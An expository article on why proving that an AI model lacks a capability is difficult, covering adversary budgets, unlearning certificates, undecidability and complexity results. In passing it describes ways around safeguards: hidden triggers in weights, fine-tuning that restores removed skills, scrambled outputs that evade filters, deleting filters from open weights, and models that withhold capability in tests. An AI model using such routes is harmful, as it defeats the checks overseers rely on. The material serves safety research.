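# Why the absence of a capability in a general-purpose AI model resists formal proof

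## What a claim of capability absence says

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that developers train on a large and varied body of data so that it can do many kinds of task. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. Governments and AI companies often want assurance that a particular model cannot do a particular thing, such as design a toxin or break into a bank's network. A *capability* is a model's ability to do a specified task to a specified standard under some permitted way of using it. *Capability absence* is the claim that no permitted way of using or modifying the model makes it do the task. Whether anyone can prove such a claim depends heavily on which uses and modifications are permitted, and people who argue about it often assume different ones.

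### From prompt to text

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes the user's text, the *prompt*, as a list of tokens and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The software adds that token to the end of the list and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a stop token or the output reaches a length limit. If the rule always picks the top-scoring token, one prompt gives one output. Otherwise, the pick depends on random numbers, and a starting value called the *random seed* determines all of them.

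The scores depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as weeks or months of computation on billions or trillions of examples, produces a base model with broad knowledge. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller, chosen dataset. Unlike prompting, it changes the weights, so it can change the model's response to any prompt. Fine-tuning can require little data; the same report cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with stronger models. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights for download, so anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them.

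A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text a model writes and then reads before it answers. Every new token goes back in as input, so a model that writes down partial results gets more computation and can refer back to those results. The same publication gives a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system that answered directly said "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in writing, then settled on the coffee bean. A tester who allowed only direct answers might have concluded that models could not solve riddles of this kind.

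### The claim as a formula

Let *M* be the model and let *J* be a judge, a procedure that reads an output and returns 1 if the output does the task to the standard and 0 if it does not. Let *P* be the permitted prompts, *F* the permitted fine-tuning procedures (including "do nothing"), *C* the reasoning chains and *R* the random seeds. Writing *f(M)* for the model after fine-tuning procedure *f*, capability absence is

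$$\forall p \in P \;\; \forall f \in F \;\; \forall c \in C \;\; \forall r \in R : \quad J\big(f(M)(p, c, r)\big) = 0.$$

A claim that a model lacks a capability means that for every prompt, fine-tuning procedure, reasoning chain and random seed, the model does not do the task to the required standard. In ordinary use the model writes its own chain, so the prompt, the weights and the seed already determine it. The chain gets a separate quantifier because someone who runs the model on their own machine can write the beginning of the chain and let the model continue.

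The claim that a capability is present has the same formula, with every "for all" replaced by "there exists" and the 0 replaced by a 1. It can be proved with one *witness*, which is a concrete prompt, or prompt and random seed, that makes the model show the capability, together with the fine-tuned weights if fine-tuning was needed. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, work this out for a narrow capability, the disclosure of a secret. Anyone who receives a leaking prompt and its random bits can check the leak by running the model once. A guarantee that the model never leaks has to hold for every prompt in the declared domain, which a handful of runs cannot establish.

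Read literally, "every random seed" makes a claim of absence false for almost any model that samples its output. Under plain sampling, every token has some chance of being chosen, however small. Even a program that typed tokens at random would, on some seed, print a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. Feng and Stiller address this by adding a rate to the claim. They write *q(p)* for the probability that prompt *p* produces a leak, and certification then means that *q(p)* ≤ *τ* for every prompt, where *τ* is a risk threshold fixed in advance. If *τ* is above zero, a model can have both an observed leak and a valid certificate. The "standard" in a claim of absence therefore has to specify how often the model must succeed before success counts.

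The formula also uses a behavioural definition of capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present, and sets out two ways to make them exact. Under the behavioural definition, model *f* has capability *g* over a set of inputs *A* if *f* approximately matches *g* on those inputs. Under the other definition, which is based on the model's internals, a circuit that can add numbers counts as a capability for addition even if no input ever activates it. The formula still covers some idle circuits, because fine-tuning might connect one to the output.

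### How many prompts there are

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly ten tokens long (less than one line of English) is

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{46},$$

or about 10^47. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need roughly 3 × 10^30 years, which is more than 10^20 times the age of the universe. At a hundred tokens the count is about 10^470. Current models accept prompts far longer than that, and the formula multiplies the count again by the seeds, the reasoning chains and the fine-tuning runs.

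There are too many prompts to check one at a time, but that alone doesn't rule out a proof. We can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even, although there are infinitely many pairs, because every even number is a multiple of two. The hard question is whether a language model has a similar structure that would let a proof cover every prompt at once.

### Four grounds for saying "it can't"

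A *proof* covers every case in the formula, and a third party can check it. (A *certificate* is any record, including such a proof, that establishes a stated claim about a model and that a third party can check.) A *statistical bound* comes from random trials: if *n* random inputs all fail, then at 95% confidence the share of inputs that would succeed is below about 3/*n*. A *failed search* means testers looked for a witness and did not find one. *Expert judgement* is a reasoned opinion based on things like the model's size, training data and the track record of similar models. People often treat these four as the same thing, and the word "cannot" in a safety document may be based on any of them.

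*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) shows how much the first three can differ. It studies edits that remove one skill from a small neural network and keep another. The networks are small enough for a solver, a program that analyzes all inputs together and can return a counterexample. One edit, which the researchers constructed for the purpose, passed a test on a grid of 40,401 inputs, but the solver then found an input on which the removed skill survived. Ordinary training produced three more such cases among 160 models. Each passed a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, and the solver found a counterexample for each. None of two million further random inputs revealed the skill, which gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of 1.5 in a million on the share of inputs where it survived. That bound was correct even though the solver had found such inputs.

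A ceiling of 1.5 in a million on the share of prompts that work would still allow about 10^41 working prompts of ten tokens, and an attacker has no reason to pick prompts at random. Sampling can also miss leaks in small domains. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and recorded the response to all 4,096 prompts in each secret's domain, so they knew which prompts leaked. Thirty combinations of secret and model state leaked on at least one prompt. A random audit of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in an expected 41% of those combinations.

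A failed search also reflects the limits of the searchers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't say how the testers elicited the behaviour is really a claim about a testing configuration. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test brought out and what the best permitted effort would bring out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests give no upper bound on capability unless the model cooperates. For a very weak model, expert judgement may in practice be the best of the four grounds, since nobody needs a theorem to believe that a network with a few thousand weights won't design a toxin. But when two experts disagree about a strong model, neither has anything the other can check.

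### What certified data deletion guarantees

One branch of machine learning already issues mathematical certificates of removal, and it is easy to mistake them for certificates of absence. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows, or no longer holds, specified knowledge. *Exact unlearning* means producing the model that training without the specified data would have produced, and the obvious way to do it is to drop the data and train again from scratch. Training involves chance, so Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exactness as equality between two probability distributions over models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, had earlier relaxed equality to closeness. Let *A* be the training algorithm, *D* the dataset, *x* the record to delete and *U* the deletion procedure. Then for every set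 *T* of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[\,U(A(D), D, x) \in T\,]}{\Pr[\,A(D \setminus \{x\}) \in T\,]} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}.$$

At *ε* = 0.1, every outcome is at most about 10% more or less likely after deletion than after retraining, so inspecting the model reveals very little about whether it was ever trained on *x*. At *ε* = 0, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Guo and colleagues achieved the guarantee for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models, by adding random noise during training and using a single corrective step.

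That inequality doesn't mention a task. It compares a model that has had data deleted with a model that never had the data, and if the second model can do the task, the certificate holds and the capability stays. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that removal works on discrete pieces of training data, not general concepts such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images under Creative Commons licences. Its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model still draws a recognizable Mickey because the set included people's own photographs of him.

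Yoon and colleagues observe that if a skill depended on the deleted data, a model that has exactly unlearned the data must lose the skill too. The certificate doesn't show whether the model will lose the skill or keep it. For approximate deletion, even the comparison with retraining is fragile. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unseen Threat* that image classifiers could still recognize slightly altered versions of deleted images that a retrained model got wrong. This affected over 7% of the deleted images in one standard dataset. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even exact unlearning leaves *re-derivation* possible, meaning that removed knowledge can be reconstructed from what the model retains or what the prompt supplies.

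### The adversary budget

The developer of Heron, a hypothetical open-weight model, has tried to remove its ability to program in Perl. The developer might make either of two claims.

*Unrestricted:* nothing that anyone does with Heron makes it output a working Perl program.

The restricted claim is that Heron outputs no program that passes a named test suite, whatever prompt it is given of up to 200 words from a fixed list of 5,000 ordinary English words. The claim applies only when the published weights are unchanged, the model has no tools and always picks the most likely token, and its reasoning and answer together take up at most 1,000 tokens.

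The unrestricted claim is false, and a counterexample is easy to find. A user can paste a Perl program into the prompt and ask for a copy. (Feng and Stiller face the same problem, because a judge that sees only the output will count protected text that the prompt supplied. The remedy is to restrict the prompts.) With more time, a user can also train the weights on Perl until little of the original Heron is left.

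The restricted claim is definite, whether or not it is true. Its *prompt domain*, the declared set of inputs it covers, is finite but too large to enumerate, at around 10^740 prompts. The other limits make up the rest of its *adversary budget*, which states what an attacker may use, such as prompts, tokens, reasoning steps, training data, compute and tools.

A small change to the budget can affect whether a claim of absence holds. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove Perl programming from public models. Models in which they edited a single layer gradually regained at least half of the lost performance from eight fine-tuning examples. For such a model, a claim of absence could hold with a training budget of zero examples and fail with a budget of eight. The way the software runs the model can also affect the result. When Feng and Stiller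 ran prompts in batches instead of singly, the verdict changed for one of 48 fine-tuned combinations of secret and model.

Some who think a general proof of absence is impossible appeal to the theory of computation, where questions about what a program will ever do are often *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Others accept that a proof may exist for a finite model, but argue that finding it is infeasible because it would take too much computation or because a trigger could be hidden in the weights. Evaluators point to the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in tests and what it can do. Critics of unlearning point to re-derivation, in which a model works out removed knowledge from what it still knows. Those who defend formal proofs give up the unrestricted claim and aim to prove absence only over a stated set of prompts. They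 then have to show that limiting reasoning length and fine-tuning can extend such a proof beyond those prompts, and that developers and regulators would have a use for the result.

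## The view that program behaviour is undecidable, so no general proof can exist

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 H. G. Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Some researchers apply both results to AI, arguing that a language model can carry out any computation and that no algorithm can decide what an arbitrary computation will do. On this view, no general method can prove that a model could never perform a dangerous task, because whether it could is a question about what a computation will do.

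### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

Computer scientists call Turing's question the *halting problem*. Suppose an algorithm *D* could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Then someone could write a program *G* that takes a program's text, uses *D* to check whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input, and does the opposite. If *D* outputs "halts", *G* loops forever, and if *D* outputs "runs forever", *G* halts. When *G* runs on its own text, *D*'s output about *G* is wrong in either case, so *D* cannot exist.

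Rice's theorem is about *semantic* properties, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input. (Code length is not semantic, and an algorithm can measure it.) A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm correctly decides a non-trivial semantic property for every program.

Capability absence meets both conditions. It depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, since it means that no input makes the program produce an output the judge accepts. It also holds for some programs, such as one that prints nothing, but not for others, such as one that prints a worked solution.

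The proof turns any algorithm for the property into an algorithm for the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard version. To find out whether a machine *M* halts on an input *w*, take some program *q* that does the task, and write a new program *M′* that works like this on any input *y*:

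1. Run *M* on *w*.
2. If that run ever finishes, run *q* on *y* and output the result.

If *M* never halts on *w*, then *M′* never reaches the second step and outputs nothing. If *M* does halt, *M′* behaves exactly like *q*. Therefore

$$M' \text{ lacks the capability} \iff M \text{ never halts on } w.$$

An algorithm that decided the left-hand side for every program would also decide the right-hand side, and Turing showed that no algorithm can.

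Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes the same construction as a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe. Anyone who runs it and sees the safe open has proof of a violation. But no procedure can confirm every program that keeps the safe shut, because for some of them this would mean proving that a computation never ends. For unrestricted programs, this gap between finding a witness and proving absence would remain even if a checker could run programs for as long as they liked.

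### Language models as general computers

Rice's theorem concerns programs in a language that can express any computation. Applying it to AI requires a reason to think language models belong in that class. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, argue that existing models are Turing-complete when they generate text one piece at a time.

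Their proof uses a *Lag system*, a simple model of computation that Hao Wang studied in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, adds the output of the matching rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. For example, a system that reads two symbols per step might have the rules *aa* → *b*, *ab* → *a* and *bb* → *ab*. Starting from *aab*, it produces *abb*, then *bba*, then *baab*. The last step added two symbols and removed one, so the string grew. A language model similarly reads text and adds to the end of it.

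Some Lag systems can imitate any computer. Lewandowski and colleagues started from a known Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols that is *universal*, meaning it can run any program described in its input. They compiled it into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, each of which reads two symbols. Of these rules, 1,843 append one symbol and 14 append two, so only those 14 make the string longer.

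The last step was to show that a language model can carry out the rules, which they call a *proof-of-simulation*. They gave each symbol its own code, a pair of tokens. They then looked for a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before every input, under which the model answers each of the 1,857 symbol pairs with the right code and then stops. If the model gets all 1,857 pairs right, it follows by induction that a run of any length is correct. Each step depends on a single pair, so if the string is correct after some number of steps, it is also correct after the next one.

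An automated search, using the rules the model had got wrong as feedback, found such a prompt for Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The prompt includes every rule. With fixed random seeds and a sampling rule that always picks the top-scoring token, the model executed all 1,857 rules correctly without any change to its weights. Determinism matters because, with even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, a run of 10,000 steps would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

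The researchers then repeated the exercise with untrained networks. A network with random weights can't follow English instructions, so they kept it frozen and trained two helper networks around it. An encoder turned each symbol into an input for the random network, and a decoder turned the random network's output back into a symbol. They tried three architectures with 30 random starting points, and at a width of 64 (tiny by current standards), all 1,857 rules worked by the end of every run.

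*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by pure mathematics. The *transformer* is the network design behind most language models, and its *attention* layers let each position in the text draw on information from the others. Earlier proofs of Turing-completeness relied on *hard* attention, which uses only the top-scoring positions. This paper covers *softmax* attention, the kind in common use, which gives every position some influence. It proves that softmax transformers with a chain of thought can imitate counter machines, which store their data as a few whole numbers and are Turing-complete. The construction needs a chain with no length limit, attention scores that scale with the logarithm of the text's length, and, for arbitrary inputs, information about how far apart tokens are. The proof shows that suitable model weights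 exist but doesn't show that any company's model has them.

### Undecidability inside the network

The argument also holds without a chain of thought. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) study transformers that read their input once and either accept or reject it. They prove that it is undecidable whether a softmax transformer with only two attention layers accepts at least one input, even when it has no information about the order of its input. If "accept" stands for doing the task, this is the question of whether a capability is absent over all prompts.

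In the proof, Feng and Stiller show that a transformer can test any polynomial condition on how often each letter occurs in a text. For instance, one transformer accepts a text exactly when the number *x* of a's and the number *y* of b's satisfy *x*² = 2*y*² + 1. It accepts a text with three a's and two b's, since 9 = 8 + 1. A general method for deciding whether a transformer accepts any text at all would therefore also decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. David Hilbert asked for a method of deciding the latter in 1900, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists. Feng and Stiller note that the case of a single softmax layer is still open.

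Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, had already proved undecidability for a more elaborate design, with hard attention and detailed information about position. The result held even when they let the precision of the network's numbers grow by only a few bits each time the input doubled in length.

Other transformers use *unique hard attention*, in which each position draws on exactly one other. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that an algorithm can decide whether two such transformers accept the same inputs, though it needs an enormous amount of memory. Unlimited input length is therefore not enough to make a transformer's behaviour undecidable. The undecidability proofs also use numbers whose precision can grow without limit as the input gets longer.

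### From malware filters to alignment

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, brought Rice's theorem into the debate about controlling language models. They considered a provider that wants to block programs that behave like malware. Whether a program is permissible depends on what it does when run, so by Rice's theorem no filter can sort all programs correctly. The undecidable question is about programs that pass through the model as text, not about the model's own abilities.

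Several papers apply the theorem to the AI system itself, usually with alignment (whether the system behaves as people intend) in place of capability. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for Turing-complete designs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites that result as one reason to give up on general guarantees, but grants that it concerns the worst case and that narrower systems may be easier to verify. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) combines the halting problem with Gödel's incompleteness theorems and concludes that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably.

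Gumbau Mezquita takes the argument furthest, applying it to systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a safety property holds now, and an algorithm must determine whether it will still hold after the system modifies its own code. If the effect of the change depends only on what the program does, then having the same safety status before and after the change is also a semantic property. If that property is non-trivial too, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide it for every program. This result is an obstacle for a developer who wants one certificate to cover a model and everything it might turn itself into.

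### A bounded model has finitely many states

All these arguments require unlimited input length, numerical precision or memory. A deployed model has limits on all three. Its *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, has a fixed maximum, and each of its numbers has a fixed number of bits.

Let *V* be the size of the vocabulary and *N* the length of the window in tokens, and assume that the software always picks the top-scoring token. The number of different texts that fit in the window is

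$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{N} V^k = \frac{V^{N+1}-1}{V-1}.$$

With two tokens and a window of three, *S* is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. Running the model once on each of these texts and recording the token it picks gives a table with *S* rows that describes the model completely. When the text outgrows the window, the software drops the oldest token, so every step leads from one row of the table to another. From any prompt, the model must either stop within *S* steps or return to a row it has already visited, in which case it repeats the same loop forever. The halting problem therefore doesn't arise, and a checker can follow the model from every prompt until it stops or revisits a row, apply the judge to the text produced by then, and report whether any text succeeded.

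Random sampling doesn't change this, since a 64-bit seed only multiplies the work by 2⁶⁴. Even fine-tuning can produce only finitely many models, because the number of weights and the number of bits in each are fixed.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 100,000 tokens, *S* is about 10^469,897, so nobody will ever build the table. That is a serious objection, but it is about the amount of computation required, and it needs arguments that Rice's theorem doesn't provide.

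In their paper on encoders, Sälzer and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a network of the kind they study accepts at least one input, provided that either the input has a maximum length or the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits. Fixed-precision arithmetic is enough even when inputs have unlimited length, because the network can distinguish only finitely many values and its information about position must eventually repeat. Commercial models have both limits.

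Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to their own argument, because real inputs, outputs and memories are bounded. They rely instead partly on the practical difficulty of detecting malware and partly on a second theorem, which does hold for bounded outputs. Suppose a model can apply any reversible scrambling that a user requests, and the filter checking its outputs has no access to the user's choice. Then any output might be a scrambled version of a forbidden text, so the filter must block everything or nothing. The theorem limits what someone can learn from inspecting an output, so a claim that a model lacks a capability must specify which ways of decoding an output count as success.

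In the Llama 4 result, Turing-completeness belongs to the model, the software loop around it and the unlimited storage together. Lewandowski and colleagues keep the memory in what they call the operational string, which can grow far beyond the context window. At each step the model receives the system prompt and the codes for two symbols, and it returns one or two more. Ordinary software stores the string, feeds in the next pair and strips out the stop markers. Llama 4 does the job of a table with 1,857 rows, and a person working from a printed copy of the table would be just as universal. If the model could return only one symbol per step, the string would never grow, and the system would have no more memory than its input takes up.

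People do run models in loops with files and tools, and an agent that can write to a disk has much more memory than its context window. But the disk is finite too. As Pérez-Acle points out, a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* states, and a program that hasn't opened the safe after that many steps never will. A claim of absence about an agent is therefore still decidable in principle, provided the claim specifies the storage and tools as part of the adversary budget.

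### One method for every program, or one proof about one program

Even if we treat 10^469,897 as infinite and models as unbounded, Rice's theorem rules out only a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. It leaves open whether we can prove something about a particular program. For example, we can prove in one line that a program that prints "no" and stops cannot design a toxin.

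Universality doesn't prevent such proofs either. The universal Lag system with 249 symbols can be given a 250th, *z*, that no rule ever appends. The new system can still run any program, but it will never write *z* unless *z* was in the starting string, which anyone can verify by reading the 1,857 rules. The proof-of-simulation for Llama 4 likewise uses a finite check and an induction to establish a fact about one model for infinitely many starting strings. It proves a capability, but Rice's theorem doesn't restrict the method to proving capabilities.

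Some individual programs do resist proof. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate of the program's safety would prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle also shows that any checker that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe one. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety from that checker and opens the safe if it finds one. If it found one, the checker would have certified an unsafe program, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut.

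That second program has to contain a copy of the checker, and it is only slightly longer than the checker's own code. None of these papers gives a reason to expect ordinary training to produce a network like this. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from programs designed to cause it, rather than from typical ones. Random programs are not trained models, so this is weak evidence about the models developers care about. It does suggest that we can infer little from the theorem alone about whether a particular model will resist proof.

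A regulator might want one procedure that works for every model submitted. If the models are bounded, exhaustive checking is such a procedure, but it is useless in practice. If they are treated as unbounded, no procedure can always give an answer and always be right. The regulator could still require a proof from each developer and reject any model without one. This would reject some safe models, which is a burden on their developers, but undecidability doesn't rule out such a requirement.

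### Building only systems that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can verify every possible AI system, and propose building only systems whose design guarantees that they halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. If its input has *L* bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^*L* inputs.

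Loops can undermine the guarantee that a system will halt. A model that generates text until it produces a stop token might never produce one, so the software cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls this model repeatedly may still run forever. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state. They also recognize that a finite limit can be too large to be useful, and suggest aiming for something like 2^80 possibilities instead of 2^1,000,000.

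Guaranteed halting does not by itself make the absence of a capability decidable. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs machine *M* on input *w* for *n* steps, does the dangerous task if *M* has halted by then, and otherwise prints "no". This program halts on every input. Yet it lacks the capability exactly when *M* never halts on *w*, so an algorithm that decided absence for all programs of this type would solve the halting problem. A limit on the input is also needed. Melo and colleagues include such a limit in their neural-network example, but their broader conclusion, that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, requires it too.

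Gumbau Mezquita objects on different grounds. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 result implies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite structures. A certificate for one finite system would therefore not cover every configuration the system might later turn itself into. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the question is decidable for any one fixed finite system, which is all a developer needs for a claim about one set of weights with stated limits on what users may do.

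Melo and colleagues also describe a way to get a guarantee without checking every input. A filter runs the judge on each output and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system never emits a rejected output. This works for any model that is certain to halt, but it leaves the model's abilities unchanged. A user can delete the filter if the weights are public, or ask for scrambled text if the judge can't read it.

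### What an untrained network can be said to have

If a model is universal and the user may supply any starting string, then the claim that it lacks a capability is false, not undecidable, for every task that some program can do. The user can put that program into the string, and the model will run it. Lewandowski and colleagues likewise conclude that when a model fails to show some computable behaviour, the fault lies in principle with the prompt. The questions that remain undecidable are about individual prompts, such as whether a given one will ever lead to a forbidden output.

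By the same reasoning, an untrained random network of width 64 would "have" the ability to design a toxin, and so would the printed table of rules, yet nobody would restrict the sale of either.

There is a case for crediting the random network, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and so cannot apply a rule that depends on two. The two symbols are combined only inside the frozen network. But the researchers trained the encoder and decoder on all 1,857 rules until every answer was right, so the information about which answers were right came from outside the network. The program for the task would have to come from outside as well. The network contributes a fixed way of mixing its inputs, and at width 64 all the random starting points did this well enough. A result that holds for all of these networks can't show what any one of them has learned, whereas a claim about a model's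 capabilities is supposed to distinguish it from other models.

Lewandowski and colleagues have a better word for what training adds, *programmability*, meaning the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. On their account, training lets people direct a network's computation in ordinary language but doesn't extend what the network can compute. Someone worried about misuse wants to know how much effort, information and outside computation an attacker would have to supply, and this varies enormously between a random network and Llama 4. Limits on these belong in the adversary budget, which can exclude learned encoders, cap prompt length so that no one can paste in a complete program, and require the answer in a form the judge can read. The restricted claim about Heron, the hypothetical model with its Perl removed, already includes all three restrictions.

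## The view that a proof exists in principle but is out of reach

Exhaustive checking would settle any claim of absence about a model with a fixed context window, but it takes far too long. Some researchers think that every other general method would also take too long, and that whoever trained the model could have hidden a behaviour that no feasible inspection would reveal. The first claim comes from computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The second comes from cryptography, which relies on problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time.

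### A network built around a logic puzzle

Take three statements *a*, *b* and *c*, each either true (1) or false (0), and three conditions on them:

$$(a \lor b) \;\land\; (\lnot a \lor c) \;\land\; (\lnot b \lor \lnot c).$$

In words, at least one of *a* and *b* is true, *c* is true if *a* is, and *b* and *c* are not both true. A small network could read a prompt of three binary digits, one for each statement, and print a forbidden string if the prompt meets all three conditions and "no" otherwise. Of the eight possible prompts, only 101 and 010 produce the forbidden string.

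Feng and Stiller build such networks from *threshold gates*, units that add up weighted inputs and fire if the sum is high enough. Each condition gets one gate. The gate for the second condition fires when *c* − *a* ≥ 0, so it stays off only when *a* is 1 and *c* is 0. A final gate fires when all the others do.

Suppose we add two more conditions, (¬*a* ∨ *b*) and (¬*b* ∨ *a*). They force *a* and *b* to have the same value, and since at least one of them is true, both are. The second original condition then makes *c* true, while the third makes it false. So no prompt triggers the enlarged network, and we have proved this without trying any. But with 300 statements and a thousand interlinked conditions, we may find no such shortcut, and there are about 2 × 10^90 prompts to try.

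The *satisfiability* problem is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. A yes answer is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the network on the prompt 101. Problems belong to the class *NP* if every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They belong to the class *co-NP* if every no answer has such evidence. "Is this network safe on every prompt?" is in co-NP, since one triggering prompt shows that the answer is no.

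A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and circuit design. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

### Certificates for every safe model

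Feng and Stiller prove that this difficulty extends to models in general. They consider any model given as an explicit circuit or time-limited program, where prompts and outputs have limited length and a judge can check an output quickly. If the model uses no randomness, deciding whether some prompt leaks is NP-complete, and certifying that none does is co-NP-complete. They prove hardness using the puzzle networks, which any general method would have to handle.

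A second consequence is that some safe models probably have no short certificate of safety. Suppose a regulator had a scheme that gave every safe model a short certificate, checkable in polynomial time, and never gave one to an unsafe model. Anyone could then prove that a set of conditions is contradictory by building the corresponding network and using its certificate as the proof. Every problem in co-NP would therefore have short proofs for its yes answers, and NP would equal co-NP. Few complexity theorists believe the two are equal. If they are not, any given scheme leaves some safe models without a short certificate, and their developers could not find one however long they searched.

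Repairing an unsafe model is probably harder than checking one. Feng and Stiller consider a developer who wants to change a model so that no prompt makes it leak, while limiting the size of the change and preserving a list of harmless outputs. Deciding whether such a change exists is complete for a class one level above NP and co-NP. The question has the form "is there a change such that for every prompt...", and it would probably be hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly.

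Difficulties similar to those with threshold gates appear in very small pieces of a transformer. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) studies a single softmax attention head that reads two tokens, each a list of numbers that may vary within set ranges. Finding the head's worst possible output is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Since there are only two tokens, the difficulty must come from the length of those lists. Even an approximate answer can be hard to get. The hardness arises because the two tokens vary together, not from the softmax formula by itself.

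### What random sampling adds

Feng and Stiller show that when a model samples its output, it can be hard to check even one prompt against the risk threshold *τ*, the highest leak rate that a claim of absence allows. Suppose a network ignores its prompt, reads its random bits as true-or-false values for the variables in a puzzle, and leaks exactly when those values solve it. Its leak rate is the fraction of all possible combinations of values that solve the puzzle, so comparing that rate with *τ* amounts to counting solutions, which appears to be much harder than finding one.

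For any fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1, certification is complete for the class co-NP^PP. This is roughly co-NP with a checker that gets answers to counting questions in one step, so certification combines the difficulty of covering every prompt with the difficulty of counting. At a threshold of exactly zero, the problem stays co-NP-complete, because one leaking prompt and seed are enough to refute the claim.

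Much of the extra difficulty comes from leak rates that lie extremely close to the threshold. An auditor who only needs to distinguish a prompt that leaks more than 60% of the time from one that leaks at most 40% can run it repeatedly and count. With *k* runs and a gap of *g* on either side of the threshold, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

$$e^{-2kg^2},$$

which for *g* = 0.1 and 500 runs is less than 1 in 20,000. Randomness is therefore a manageable problem for an auditor who can tolerate a margin and already has a prompt to check. The auditor still has to cover all the other prompts.

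### Inputs of unlimited length

Complexity theorists measure the computation a problem requires against the length of its description, which can include a limit on input length. A limit of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but allows inputs a million tokens long. Sälzer and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of transformer encoder accepts at least one input within such a limit. They prove that the problem is NP-complete if the limit's full value counts toward the description's length. If only its digits count, the problem is complete for *NEXPTIME*, the class of problems whose yes answers a computer can check in exponential time, given evidence that may be exponentially long.

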